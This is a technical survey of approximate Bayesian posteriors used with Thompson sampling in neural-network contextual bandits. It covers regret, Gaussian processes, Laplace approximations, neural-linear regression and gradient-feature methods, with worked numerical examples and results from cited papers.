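# Laplace, dropout, bootstrap and Gaussian-process posteriors compared in neural-network bandits and reinforcement learning

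## Bandits, regret and Thompson sampling

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among actions whose average rewards are initially unknown and can be learned only by trying them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, because a gambler facing several machines has to decide how many coins to spend finding out which one pays best. W. R. Thompson studied the problem in 1933 for clinical trials, where doctors want to treat their current patients well and also learn which treatment works. The same problem now arises when a website picks an advertisement for a visitor.

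Many bandit systems predict rewards with a neural network. The network predicts a reward for each action but gives no measure of how well the data support that prediction, so the agent cannot tell a poor action from one it has hardly tried. A Bayesian posterior distribution provides such a measure, but it cannot be computed exactly for a neural network of useful size, so practitioners use substitutes. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the trained weights, dropout switches off random parts of the network, and the bootstrap trains several networks on different resamples of the data. A Gaussian process replaces the network with a model of functions whose posterior has an exact formula. These methods differ in what they treat as uncertain, so the agents built on them make different choices and earn different rewards.

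### The contextual bandit and its regret

In a contextual bandit the agent sees some information before each choice. At round t a context xₜ arrives, a list of numbers describing, say, a website visitor. The agent picks one of K actions, also known as arms, and receives a reward

rₜ = f(xₜ, aₜ) + εₜ

where f is the unknown average reward of that action in that context and εₜ is noise that averages to zero. Tan, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *PFN-TS*, state the problem in this form. Ordinary supervised learning supplies the right answer with every training example. Here the agent sees the reward of the chosen action only, and never finds out what the other K − 1 would have paid.

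Regret is the price of not knowing f. It adds up, over T rounds, the gap between the average reward of the best action aₜ* and that of the chosen one:

Regret(T) = Σₜ [ f(xₜ, aₜ*) − f(xₜ, aₜ) ]

Cumulative regret is the total, over all steps, of the difference between the best action's average reward and the chosen action's average reward. Because it uses averages, a lucky payout from a bad action does not lower it. *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018), a benchmark of approximate posteriors, reports both cumulative regret and simple regret, which is the loss per step at the end of the run, estimated from the last 500 steps. An agent that experiments heavily early on can have a large cumulative regret and a small simple regret.

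Theorists mostly care about how cumulative regret grows. An agent that loses 0.1 every round has lost 1,000 after 10,000 rounds. Its regret is linear, and it has in effect stopped learning. If regret grows like √T, an agent that has lost 10 after 100 rounds has lost 100 after 10,000, and its average loss per round has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01.

### Noise, missing knowledge and the posterior

An agent can fail to predict a reward because rewards are noisy or because it does not know f. Epistemic uncertainty is the part due to not knowing f, and is commonly defined as the part that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that this definition needs a qualification, because the data have to come from the right inputs. In its example, all the training labels are coin flips observed at one input, with no bearing on a second. No number of them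 reduces the uncertainty at the second input, but a single observation there removes it completely. Similarly, if the model treats the arms as unrelated, the agent learns nothing about an untried arm B from a million pulls of arm A.

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a distribution over possible reward functions before any data, and uses Bayes' rule to turn it into the posterior, the distribution given the data so far. In an example with two arms and no context, each arm's average reward has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), and the noise in each reward is normal with variance 1. After n pulls of an arm with an observed mean reward of m, the posterior for its average reward is normal with mean nm/(n + 1) and variance 1/(n + 1).

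Suppose the agent has pulled arm A 99 times, with a mean reward of 0.5, and arm B 3 times, with a mean reward of 0.3. The posterior for A is N(0.495, 0.01) and the posterior for B is N(0.225, 0.25). A's posterior mean is 0.27 higher, but B's standard deviation is 0.5, five times A's, so B could easily be the better arm.

### Greedy, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling

The agents in the table differ only in how they pick an action. In each round, they all observe the context, pick an action, observe its reward and update the posterior.

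| Agent | How it picks in each round | Choices of arm B in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Compute each action's posterior mean reward and take the highest | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1) | With probability 1 − ε act greedily, otherwise pick uniformly at random | 5% |
| Thompson sampling | Draw one reward function from the posterior and take the action that is best under it | 30% |

Thompson sampling chooses B about 30% of the time because the difference between the two draws, B minus A, is normal with mean −0.27 and variance 0.26, and so exceeds zero with probability 0.298. This is also the posterior probability that B is the better arm. In general, Thompson sampling chooses each arm with the posterior probability that it is the best one, which is why the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives "probability matching" as another name for the method.

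The greedy agent will almost certainly stay with A, because it would return to B only if A's estimate fell below 0.225, which is very unlikely after 99 pulls. It may therefore never learn that B was better. Epsilon-greedy does return to B, but at a rate that doesn't depend on what it has learnt. Thompson sampling explores less as evidence accumulates. If B receives 96 more pulls and its posterior mean stays at 0.225, B's share of the choices drops to about 3%.

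*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) compares Thompson sampling with epsilon-greedy on a bandit with three arms. Two arms have about a thousand pulls each and estimated success rates of 0.6 and 0.4. The third has a handful of pulls and an estimate of 0.4. Thompson sampling picks the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Epsilon-greedy divides its exploratory pulls evenly, so the second arm, which is almost certainly worse than the first, gets as many as the barely tested third arm.

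Russo and colleagues stress that the agent draws a plausible average reward, never a plausible single reward. In the two-arm example, an agent that drew single rewards, noise included, would pick B 43% of the time. If the gap between the arms stayed the same, that share would settle at 42% however much data the agent collected. The distinction matters in practice for Tan and colleagues, whose pretrained networks predict the next noisy reward, so much of their method is devoted to recovering the uncertainty about the average.

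### Where Thompson sampling itself falls short

Thompson sampling is a heuristic that was not derived by solving for an optimal policy. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, treat the posterior as the state of a planning problem and solve for the policy that minimises the sum of squared expected regrets. In simulations with one arm of known reward 0 and another with prior N(0, 1), that policy had substantially lower cumulative regret than Thompson sampling.

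One weakness of Thompson sampling is that it ignores the horizon, the number of rounds left. With one round left in the example above, A is the right choice because anything learnt about B can no longer be used. Thompson sampling still picks B 30% of the time and loses 0.27 on average when it does.

Thompson sampling also never takes an action solely for the information it provides. Russo and colleagues describe a problem with k ordinary actions, one with reward 1 and the rest with reward 0, plus a revealing action whose small reward identifies the best action. The revealing action can never be the best one, so Thompson sampling never takes it and instead tries the ordinary actions one by one. With k = 100, its regret averages 49.5 before it finds the best action, whereas taking the revealing action once would have added less than 1. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*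 (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) proposes a rule that accounts for the value of information by minimising the ratio of squared expected regret to the information gained about which action is best.

Most comparisons of approximate posteriors use Thompson sampling despite its flaws, because it requires only a sample from the posterior. Those flaws matter when interpreting the results, since an approximation can beat the exact posterior in a short run by exploring less.

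### The model case: Bayesian linear regression

The two-arm calculation extends to contexts if the average reward is linear in the context. Say that in context x an arm pays xᵀβ on average, with β a vector of d unknown weights. Stack the contexts in which the agent pulled that arm as the rows of a matrix X, and the rewards it received as a vector Y. With noise variance σ² and the prior N(μ₀, σ²Λ₀⁻¹) on β, the posterior is exactly N(μ, σ²Σ), where

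Σ = (XᵀX + Λ₀)⁻¹

μ = Σ(Λ₀μ₀ + XᵀY)

The estimated average reward in context x is xᵀμ, and its variance is σ²xᵀΣx. With one feature that always equals 1, a prior mean of 0, and Λ₀ and σ² both set to 1, these formulas reproduce the numbers for A and B. Riquelme and colleagues also treat σ² as unknown and estimate it separately for each arm, which makes early exploration more aggressive.

The covariance Σ depends on the contexts in which the agent has tried the arm, but not on the rewards. For example, suppose there are two features, Λ₀ is the identity matrix, σ² = 1, and the agent pulls an arm ten times, always in context (1, 0). The variance of its estimate for that context falls from 1 to 1/11. The variance for context (0, 1) stays at 1, so Thompson sampling will keep trying the arm there. Approximations for neural networks are meant to reproduce this behaviour, with uncertainty that is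 low near the data and higher away from it, using little computation per round.

Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, proved that with d features and T rounds, the regret of a linear sampler of this type grows no faster than d^(3/2)√T, up to logarithmic factors. That is within a factor of √d of the best that any algorithm can achieve. Even in this linear setting, the proof applies to a distribution much wider than the exact posterior, because the sampler multiplies the posterior standard deviation by √(9d ln(T/δ)), where δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. For 20 features, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, that factor is about 47.

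### Why a neural network has no such formula

Bayes' rule applies to a network's weights θ just as it does to β:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

For any particular weights, the numerator is easy to compute. The denominator, p(D), is hard because it averages the probability of the data over every possible setting of the weights, an integral with as many dimensions as the network has weights. In the linear model, the integrand is a bell curve and the integral has a closed form. A network's layers are nonlinear, and its posterior has many separate peaks. Some peaks are duplicates, because swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of 100 units therefore has 100! equivalent orderings. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) notes that this kind of redundancy slows sampling.

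In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to get as close to the true posterior as computing power allowed. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that converges to the exact posterior if it runs long enough. They ran it on 512 TPU chips, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. Even then, their diagnostics showed that separate runs were still sampling from different distributions for some weights, although the predictions agreed much better. Ensembles and samplers that need less computation often predicted well, but their predictive distributions differed from those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

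Sampling now takes much less compute. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that, from a good starting point, it takes about as much as the initial training. They collect four sets of results, ranging from an image classifier with 11 million weights to the fine-tuning of 218 million of a language model's 8 billion weights. Samplers match or beat ensembles and other standard baselines on every measure except the language model's loss on English text. However, these samplers are still approximate, and the evidence comes from fixed datasets. A bandit agent's dataset grows every round, so it has to repeat the sampling.

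### Why errors in the posterior cost more here

In ordinary prediction, a poor posterior only gives poor error bars, but in a bandit it also affects which data the agent collects next. Suppose an approximation gets the mean of arm B in the earlier example right but puts its standard deviation at one sixth instead of one half. Thompson sampling then tries B 8% of the time instead of 30%. The approximation still forecasts B's next reward nearly as well as the exact posterior, with an expected loss of about 0.01 in log-likelihood, because reward noise accounts for most of the uncertainty in both forecasts. A test of predictive accuracy would therefore barely separate the two, despite the almost fourfold difference in exploration.

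An agent that wrongly neglects an arm gets no data that could correct the error. Riquelme and colleagues point out that the approximate and exact posteriors may even eventually agree closely on the data such an agent has gathered, although its regret is already very high.

In *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) simulated two arms with mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 and a prior that favoured the worse one. Multiplying the posterior's standard deviation by 4.5 made the agent pull the worse arm too often, and multiplying it by 0.3 made it commit to that arm. Over 100 rounds, both versions had more regret than exact sampling. The paper also proves that a constant error, however small, can produce linear regret. When the approximation is too narrow, random pulls at a slowly vanishing rate can fix this under some measures of error, but the paper found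 no such remedy for approximations that over-explore. These examples are constructed worst cases, and real approximations may do better. *PFN-TS* includes a regret bound that weights the error at round t by the number of rounds left, so in a run of 2,000 rounds an error at the start counts 2,000 times as much as the same error at the end.

### What the tests isolate

Researchers have compared approximate posteriors in seven kinds of test, including linear bandits, bandits built from real datasets, and the wheel bandit. In a linear bandit the exact posterior is available, so researchers can attribute any difference in regret to the approximation and directly observe the feedback loop between the posterior and the data the agent collects. Bandits built from real datasets also require learning useful features from messy inputs, though some of them need little exploration. The wheel bandit is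 a simple artificial problem with one parameter that makes large rewards rarer and so increases the need to explore.

Random-network bandits take their reward function from a randomly generated neural network, so the designers know what kind of function the agent faces. They test whether good predictions for one outcome at a time are enough, or whether the agent needs good joint predictions for several outcomes. DeepSea, an artificial exploration puzzle, and the Atari video games add actions whose rewards arrive many steps later. In text moderation and recommendation with large pretrained networks, the main concern is compute, since training ten copies of such a model is rarely practical. In choosing scientific experiments, each observation is expensive and datasets stay small, so an exact Gaussian process is still feasible and the benefit of using a neural network instead is least clear.

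## Gaussian processes, Laplace approximations and Bayesian last layers

Bayesian linear regression has an exact posterior because the average reward is a weighted sum of known features. Several approximations for neural networks reuse that calculation with different features. A Gaussian process replaces the features with a kernel, which can represent infinitely many features. The Laplace approximation treats the network as a linear function of its weights near the trained solution. Neural-linear runs the regression on the outputs of the last hidden layer. Where each method is overconfident depends largely on which features it uses and whether it treats them as known.

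### Gaussian-process regression

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. A mean function, usually set to zero, and a kernel k(x, x′) specify it completely. The kernel is the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. The commonly used squared-exponential kernel, exp(−½|x − x′|²), makes values at nearby inputs almost perfectly correlated and values at inputs more than about three units apart almost independent, so using it amounts to assuming that the function is smooth.

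Suppose the agent has N rewards, collected in a vector y, with noise variance σ². Let K be the N × N matrix of kernel values between the observed inputs, and k(x) the vector of kernel values between a new input x and the observed ones. The average reward at x then has a normal posterior with

mean(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x)

The textbook chapter *Gaussian Processes* derives these formulas by conditioning a multivariate normal distribution, and they are exact when the noise is Gaussian. With the kernel xᵀx′, they give the same predictions as Bayesian linear regression with the prior N(0, I) on the weights.

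After one observation, a reward of 1 at x = 0 with noise variance 0.25, a Gaussian process with the squared-exponential kernel has posterior mean 0.80 and variance 0.20 at x = 0. At x = 1 the mean is 0.49 and the variance is 0.71. At x = 3 the mean is 0.01 and the variance is 1.00, its value before any data.

The kernel determines which contexts count as similar, and the formulas can't correct a poor choice. For their bandit benchmark, Riquelme and colleagues multiplied a kernel over contexts by a kernel over arms, with a learned vector for each arm, so that a reward from one arm could inform the estimates for similar arms. They fitted the kernel's parameters by maximising the probability of the observed rewards. Even with fitting, a kernel's performance varies a lot by dataset. In *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) compared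 ten methods on five small regression datasets. The squared-exponential Gaussian process had the best predictive loss on two of them and the worst on Boston house prices.

The larger obstacle is computation. The number of operations needed to factorise K + σ²I is proportional to N³, which is on the order of a billion for 1,000 observations and a trillion for 10,000. With 10,000 observations, the matrix also has 100 million entries. Riquelme and colleagues stopped adding observations after the first 1,000, which worked significantly better than giving the Gaussian process a random sample of the inputs. But the posterior stops narrowing once it receives no more data, so the agent keeps exploring at a rate set early in the run.

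Sparse Gaussian processes summarise the data with a small set of artificial observations, called inducing points, tuned to keep the approximation close to the full posterior. Riquelme and colleagues built one with 300 inducing points, so it never has to factorise a matrix larger than 300 by 300, however long the run. It performed about as well as the version that stopped at 1,000 observations, so they reported only the results for that version.

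Gaussian processes are also a limiting case of neural networks. If a network's weights have a Gaussian prior, its distribution over functions converges to a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units grows without bound, a result that Riquelme and colleagues trace to Radford Neal's 1994 work. The architecture determines the kernel, which does not depend on the data, whereas a finite network adapts its features as it trains. The limit helps to explain why Gaussian formulas suit wide networks, but it loses the learned features that make networks attractive for images and text.

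### The Laplace approximation

Networks usually train by minimising a loss that adds up the errors on the data and a penalty on large weights. Up to a constant, that loss is the negative logarithm of a posterior: squared error corresponds to Gaussian noise, cross-entropy to categorical outcomes, and the penalty to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. The trained weights θ* therefore sit at a peak of the posterior. The Laplace approximation, which goes back to a paper by Pierre-Simon Laplace of 1774, fits a parabola to the loss L there. The slope is zero at the peak, which leaves

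L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*)

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ*. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L), so the approximation is the normal distribution N(θ*, H⁻¹). Steep directions get little uncertainty and flat directions get a lot. If the loss has a curvature of 100 in one weight and the others stay fixed, that weight gets a standard deviation of 0.1.

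David MacKay made the first extensive study of the Laplace approximation for neural networks in 1992, according to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023). In *Laplace Redux* (2021), Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues argued that deep-learning researchers had neglected it because they wrongly believed it was computationally demanding and performed poorly. They also released a software library for it. Its main practical advantage is that it works on an already trained network, and the only extra step is to compute the curvature from the training data.

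The same parabola gives an estimate of p(D), the integral that has no closed form for a network:

p(D) ≈ exp(−L(θ*)) (2π)^(P/2) (det H)^(−1/2)

where P is the number of weights. Practitioners can choose the prior variance by maximising this quantity, with no need for validation data. That suits a bandit agent, which has little data to set aside at the start, when the prior matters most.

#### Dropping the network's second derivatives

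For a network, the exact Hessian has two parts besides the prior. One contains the first derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights, and the other contains the second derivatives multiplied by the prediction errors. The second part is too expensive to compute, and it can make the Hessian indefinite, in which case some "variances" come out negative. The generalised Gauss-Newton approximation drops it:

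H ≈ S₀⁻¹ + Σₙ JₙᵀΛₙJₙ

Here S₀ is the prior covariance, Jₙ holds the first derivatives of the output for observation n, and Λₙ is that observation's precision. For Gaussian rewards, Λₙ is 1/σ². For a click or no-click reward with predicted probability p, Λₙ is p(1 − p), so an observation predicted at 1% counts about a twenty-fifth as much as one predicted at 50%.

Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, pointed out that the dropped term is exactly zero for a model that is linear in its weights. They concluded that the Gauss-Newton step changes the model, replacing the network with

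f_lin(x, θ) = f(x, θ*) + J(x)(θ − θ*)

and that predictions should come from this replacement too. The reward at x then has a normal posterior with mean f(x, θ*), the network's ordinary prediction, and variance J(x)H⁻¹J(x)ᵀ. This is Bayesian linear regression again, with the derivatives J(x) as the features.

The alternative is to draw weights from N(θ*, H⁻¹) and run the original network with them, but this can give very poor predictions. Immer and colleagues showed why with a two-weight model, f(x) = 5 tanh(wx + b), fitted to labels that switch from 0 to 1 at x = 0. The true posterior, sampled 100,000 times by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, was skewed. The Laplace Gaussian is symmetric, so it extends into regions where the true posterior has almost no mass. Weights drawn from those regions gave extremely wrong predictions in the original model, and averaging over them produced a poor fit. The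 linearised model, with the same Gaussian, closely matched the Monte Carlo result and also did much better on several standard classification datasets.

A Thompson sampler chooses each action from a single draw, so an implausible set of weights leads to a bad choice. *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues, 2024) nonetheless describes its agents as drawing weights and evaluating the network at them, which is simpler to implement.

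#### What the parabola assumes

The Laplace expansion requires training to have reached the peak of the posterior. Bandit agents seldom train for that long. By default, the benchmark by Riquelme and colleagues trained on only 20 or 100 mini-batches every 20 rounds. Immer and colleagues instead linearise the network at its current weights and compute the posterior of the linear model, which takes a single step when the noise is Gaussian. This sometimes improved predictions in their small experiments but required more computation.

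A Laplace approximation also describes only one peak of the posterior. This matters if it misses peaks that fit the data equally well but predict different rewards in new contexts, because the disagreement between those predictions is epistemic uncertainty. Missing peaks that differ only in the order of the hidden units is harmless, because they all give the same function. Daxberger and colleagues acknowledge the single-peak limitation but report that one peak often does well in practice.

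Their image experiments partly support both sides. A network trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset had an average confidence of 76% on images from outside the training distribution. Laplace reduced this to 69% and an ensemble of networks to 65%. Separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones by confidence was harder, and there Laplace scored 92.2 out of 100, compared with 92.1 for the plain network and 94.0 for the ensemble. The ensemble, variational inference and a sampling method required two to five times as much computation as a single network, while Laplace required almost no extra.

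### Cheaper forms of the Hessian

The Gauss-Newton matrix still has one row and one column per weight. Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, tested their methods on a bandit with a network of seven inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output. This network has 11,001 weights, which is tiny by current standards, but its full matrix has 121 million entries, and inverting it takes on the order of a trillion operations. The table gives the number of values each form stores for this network.

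| Form | Correlations it keeps | Values stored | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | All | 121 million | Too costly to invert after every retraining |
| Sub-network of 500 weights | All those among the chosen weights | 250,000 | Variance too small, by an amount that depends on the choice |
| Kronecker-factored | Within each layer, in simplified form | About 40,000 | Ignores correlations between layers |
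| Diagonal | None | 11,001 | Treats every weight as independent |
| Last layer | All those among the 101 output weights | 10,201 | Treats the features as known |

The Kronecker-factored form (KFAC) treats layers as independent of one another. Within a layer, it assumes that the inputs are independent of the gradients flowing back into the layer. The layer's block of the matrix then becomes the Kronecker product of two small matrices, one with the dimension of the layer's input and the other with the dimension of its output. Inverting the block requires inverting only those two. *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021) also shows that, after the small matrices are decomposed once, trying another prior variance takes only as much computation as a pass over the weights.

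A diagonal approximation goes further and ignores all correlations between weights. MacKay advised against it, and Daxberger and colleagues found it significantly worse than the Kronecker-factored form on image classification, but it scales to any network. Felicioni and colleagues used it for a language model with 124 million weights. Each diagonal entry of their posterior precision matrix is the prior precision plus 1/σ² times the sum, over all observations, of the squared derivative of the predicted reward with respect to the corresponding weight.

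Their version also avoids revisiting old data. After each batch, the agent computes the curvature for that batch alone and adds it to a running total. While training on the next batch, it penalises moving weights away from their previous values, more heavily for weights with high curvature. However, each term in the total reflects the weights as they were when that batch arrived, and the network has changed since.

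#### Choosing a sub-network

A sub-network Laplace approximation keeps the exact matrix for a chosen subset of weights and fixes the others at their trained values. Daxberger et al. earlier proposed keeping the weights with the largest variances, estimated from the diagonal of the Hessian. Raha et al. argue that this picks the wrong weights. The variance of a prediction is g(x)ᵀH⁻¹g(x), where g(x) is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. A weight can have a large variance because the output hardly depends on it, and its uncertainty then has almost no effect on predictions.

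Gradient-Laplace averages the squared derivative of the output with respect to each weight over a reference dataset, and keeps the k weights with the largest averages. Greedy-Laplace starts with the 2k weights with the largest averages and picks k of them one at a time. It takes the weight with the largest diagonal entry in the current precision matrix, then updates the matrix to account for that weight's removal. The extra computation grows with k³, but the method accounts for correlations that Gradient-Laplace ignores.

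Raha and colleagues prove that, on average over inputs, no sub-network approximation gives a larger predictive variance than the full linearised Laplace posterior, and that adding weights to a subset never widens the gap. Intuitively, fixing some weights removes their contribution to the uncertainty. They also prove that, as the amount of data grows, Gradient-Laplace becomes the best subset of its size and the largest-variance rule becomes the worst. This second result needs strong assumptions, including equal prior variances and a gradient matrix made up of a diagonal part and a part that treats all weights alike.

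Tests without those assumptions support the same conclusion. On a network with 98,801 weights that predicted the release year of songs, keeping more weights with Gradient-Laplace or Greedy-Laplace brought the predictive standard deviation much closer to that of the full Laplace posterior. The older rules narrowed the gap much less. On an image network with 1.7 million weights, Greedy-Laplace was consistently closer than Gradient-Laplace.

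### Mean-field variational inference

The Laplace approximation adds a Gaussian after training, whereas variational inference learns one during training. The mean-field version gives every weight an independent normal distribution and adjusts the means and variances to minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between this approximation and the true posterior. Bayes by Backprop, the best-known implementation for networks, does this by gradient descent, drawing random weights at each training step. Learning a mean and a variance for each weight doubles the number of parameters. The divergence heavily penalises putting probability where the posterior has little, so the fitted variances tend to be too small and the agent may explore too little. Riquelme and colleagues identify a second problem that is specific to bandits. The same optimisation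 produces both the predictions and the uncertainty, so both are poor if the agent has to act before the optimisation finishes. Training for longer between decisions proved essential for these methods.

### Neural-linear

Neural-linear separates the two jobs. The network learns features, and an exact Bayesian linear regression on those features supplies the uncertainty. Riquelme and colleagues, following earlier work by Jasper Snoek and others on optimising expensive functions, run it as follows:

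1. Train the network to predict rewards, and take the outputs of its last hidden layer, z(x), as the features of context x.
2. For each action, fit a Bayesian linear regression of that action's rewards on z(x), ignoring the network's own output weights.
3. In each round, draw one set of regression weights per action and take the action with the highest predicted reward.
4. Add the new observation to the chosen action's regression at once.
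5. After every retraining of the network, pass all the stored contexts through it again and refit the regressions from scratch.

With a prior mean of zero and n observations, the posterior for an action's noise variance σ² is an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters a₀ + n/2 and b₀ + ½(YᵀY − μᵀΣ⁻¹μ). The second parameter grows with the regression's error on the rewards. The agent draws σ² from this distribution and then draws the weights from N(μ, σ²Σ).

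With r features, the regression for one action uses an r × r matrix, regardless of the number of observations N. Refitting takes on the order of Nr² + r³ operations. For 10,000 observations and 100 features, that is about 100 million operations, ten thousand times fewer than for an exact Gaussian process.

#### An example with two features

Suppose the last hidden layer has two units, the noise variance is 1, and the prior on an arm's two regression weights is N(0, I). The agent has pulled the arm twice. In the first context the features were (1, 0) and the reward was 1. In the second they were (1, 1) and the reward was 2. Stack the features as the rows of a matrix Z and the rewards as a vector Y. Then

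ZᵀZ + I = [3 1; 1 2]

Σ = (ZᵀZ + I)⁻¹ = [0.4 −0.2; −0.2 0.6]

μ = ΣZᵀY = Σ(3, 2)ᵀ = (0.8, 0.6)

where a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. The off-diagonal entries are negative because the second observation depends only on the sum of the two weights, so if one is higher the other is probably lower.

The next context has features (0, 1), a combination the agent has not seen. The arm's average reward there has the posterior N(0.6, 0.6). If a second arm is known to give a reward of exactly 1, a greedy agent takes the second arm, whereas Thompson sampling takes the first with probability 0.30. If it takes the first arm and the reward is 0, the precision matrix becomes [3 1; 1 3], the posterior for the same context becomes N(0.375, 0.375), and the probability of choosing that arm there again falls to 0.15.

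The precision matrix is only valid for the features that produced it, so it needs refitting when the network is retrained. If retraining changes the features of the second of the two original observations from (1, 1) to (1, 2), the correct precision matrix is [3 2; 2 5], and the variance for features (0, 1) is 0.27. An agent that kept the old matrix would still use 0.60 and explore the arm too often.

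#### When it equals last-layer Laplace

Last-layer Laplace applies the Gauss-Newton formula to the output weights alone. The output is linear in those weights, so linearising the model does not change it. In the example, training the output layer means minimising ½Σ(y − zᵀβ)² + ½|β|². The minimum is at β = (0.8, 0.6), where the matrix of second derivatives is [3 1; 1 2], so Laplace gives exactly the same posterior as the regression.

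Neural-linear and last-layer Laplace agree whenever the features and the prior are the same, the noise is Gaussian with a known variance, and the output weights have been trained to the minimum on the same data. They can differ in a bandit for several reasons. Neural-linear recomputes the mean from the regression, so an undertrained output layer doesn't affect it, while Laplace centres its Gaussian on the output weights that training produced. For clicks and other binary rewards, Laplace can use the appropriate likelihood, but its posterior is then only approximate. Felicioni and colleagues note that their last-layer version is equivalent to the regression only within a single batch, because the features change between batches while the curvature already accumulated does not.

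### Uncertainty about the features

Neural-linear treats the features as certain, although the network learned them from the same limited data. If both hidden units in the example are off, the features are (0, 0) and the regression predicts a reward of 0 with variance 0, even for a context unlike any in the data. Adding the usual constant feature keeps the variance above 0, but every context that switches off both units still gets the same prediction and variance. More generally, two contexts with the same last-layer features get the same posterior, however different the contexts are.

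The last layer is a sub-network, so by the theorem of Raha and colleagues, its average predictive variance cannot exceed that of the full linearised Laplace posterior. Whether this affects regret depends on the problem. Felicioni and colleagues accept that fixing the earlier weights can reduce exploration, but argue that using the exact matrix over the last layer improves the exploration that remains. The full Laplace posterior is also an approximation, so a method with less variance does not necessarily underestimate uncertainty.

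#### Gradients of the whole network as features

Bayesian linear regression can include uncertainty in the earlier layers by using the gradient g(x) of the output with respect to all the weights as its features. The entries of g(x) for the output weights are the last-layer features z(x). This regression gives the same variance as linearised Laplace over the whole network, and the inner product g(x)ᵀg(x′) defines the neural tangent kernel. In the infinite-width limit, the last-layer features and the full gradients give different Gaussian processes, and the gradient-based one also includes the contribution of the earlier layers.

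NeuralUCB, introduced in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (2019), uses these features without sampling. It scores each arm by its predicted reward plus a bonus proportional to the prediction's standard deviation, and picks the arm with the highest score. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Thompson Sampling*, draw each arm's reward from a normal distribution whose mean is the network's prediction and whose variance is computed from the gradients. They prove that, for bounded reward functions, regret grows no faster than √T up to other factors. *Efficient Online Bayesian Inference for Neural Bandits* (2021) points out that this variance formula is the one used in linear Thompson sampling, with the gradients in place of the contexts.

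Proofs of this kind rely on very wide networks, whose gradient features barely change during training, whereas practical networks get much of their accuracy from changes in their features. *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* also describes a variant that fixes the gradients at their starting values and has a comparable regret bound, but suggests that it would do worse in practice because the fixed kernel cannot represent everything a trained network can.

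The other objection is computational, because a matrix over all the gradients has as many rows as the network has weights. Implementations therefore often keep only its diagonal. *Learning Neural Contextual Bandits Through Perturbed Rewards* (2022) describes the computational overhead of both methods as prohibitive and avoids the matrix entirely by adding random noise to the stored rewards, training on them and acting greedily. The paper proves that regret still grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

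*Sample-Then-Optimize Batch Neural Thompson Sampling* (2022) also replaces matrix inversion with training. Each run trains a model, and the trained model is one draw from a Gaussian-process posterior. If the model is linear in the gradient features, the posterior uses the finite network's kernel. If the model is the network itself, the result holds in the infinite-width limit. A factor β scales the standard deviation of the draws without changing their mean, much like the widening in Agrawal and Goyal's linear sampler.

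#### Putting some of the missing variance back into the last layer

The method of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues keeps the small matrix of a last-layer regression and estimates what the earlier layers would have added. It assumes that the gradients for the earlier layers are approximately a linear function of the last-layer features, A z(x), and finds A by least squares on the training data. The posterior variance for features z is then

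zᵀ(ZᵀZ/σ² + (I + AᵀA)⁻¹)⁻¹z

The only change from the ordinary regression is to the prior covariance of the output weights, which goes from I to I + AᵀA. This cannot reduce the variance, which is the paper's main guarantee. The network's gradients determine how much the prior variance increases in each direction, whereas simply raising the prior variance would increase it equally in all directions.

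In the two-feature example, suppose each hidden unit has a single incoming weight, currently 1, so that unit i outputs max(0, wᵢxᵢ). The output weights are 0.8 and 0.6, so the derivatives of the prediction with respect to w₁ and w₂ are 0.8z₁ and 0.6z₂. A is therefore diagonal with entries 0.8 and 0.6, and the prior variances rise from 1 to 1.64 and 1.36. With the two original observations, the variance rises from 0.40 to 0.49 for features (1, 0) and from 0.60 to 0.74 for features (0, 1). The linear assumption holds exactly here, so a regression on all four derivatives would give the same variances.

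The assumption holds only approximately in a real network. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues justify it with evidence that a few directions dominate the neural tangent kernel, and note that the error depends on how well the last-layer features span those directions. The correction acts on the last-layer features, so it cannot distinguish two contexts with the same features, and the variance at (0, 0) in the example is still zero.

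Posterior inference with the new method takes as much computation as with a plain last layer, and less if it uses a random subset of the data. An exact Gaussian process on the full gradients takes on the order of N³ + N²P operations for N data points and P parameters. The new method had a lower average predictive loss than the plain last layer on all five regression datasets. On the concrete-strength dataset, for example, the loss was 3.10 instead of 3.39. Using only 40% of the data changed these results very little. On the wheel bandit, the new method's regret was less than half that of the plain last layer at every level of difficulty.

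## Dropout, parameter noise, bootstrapped ensembles and epinets

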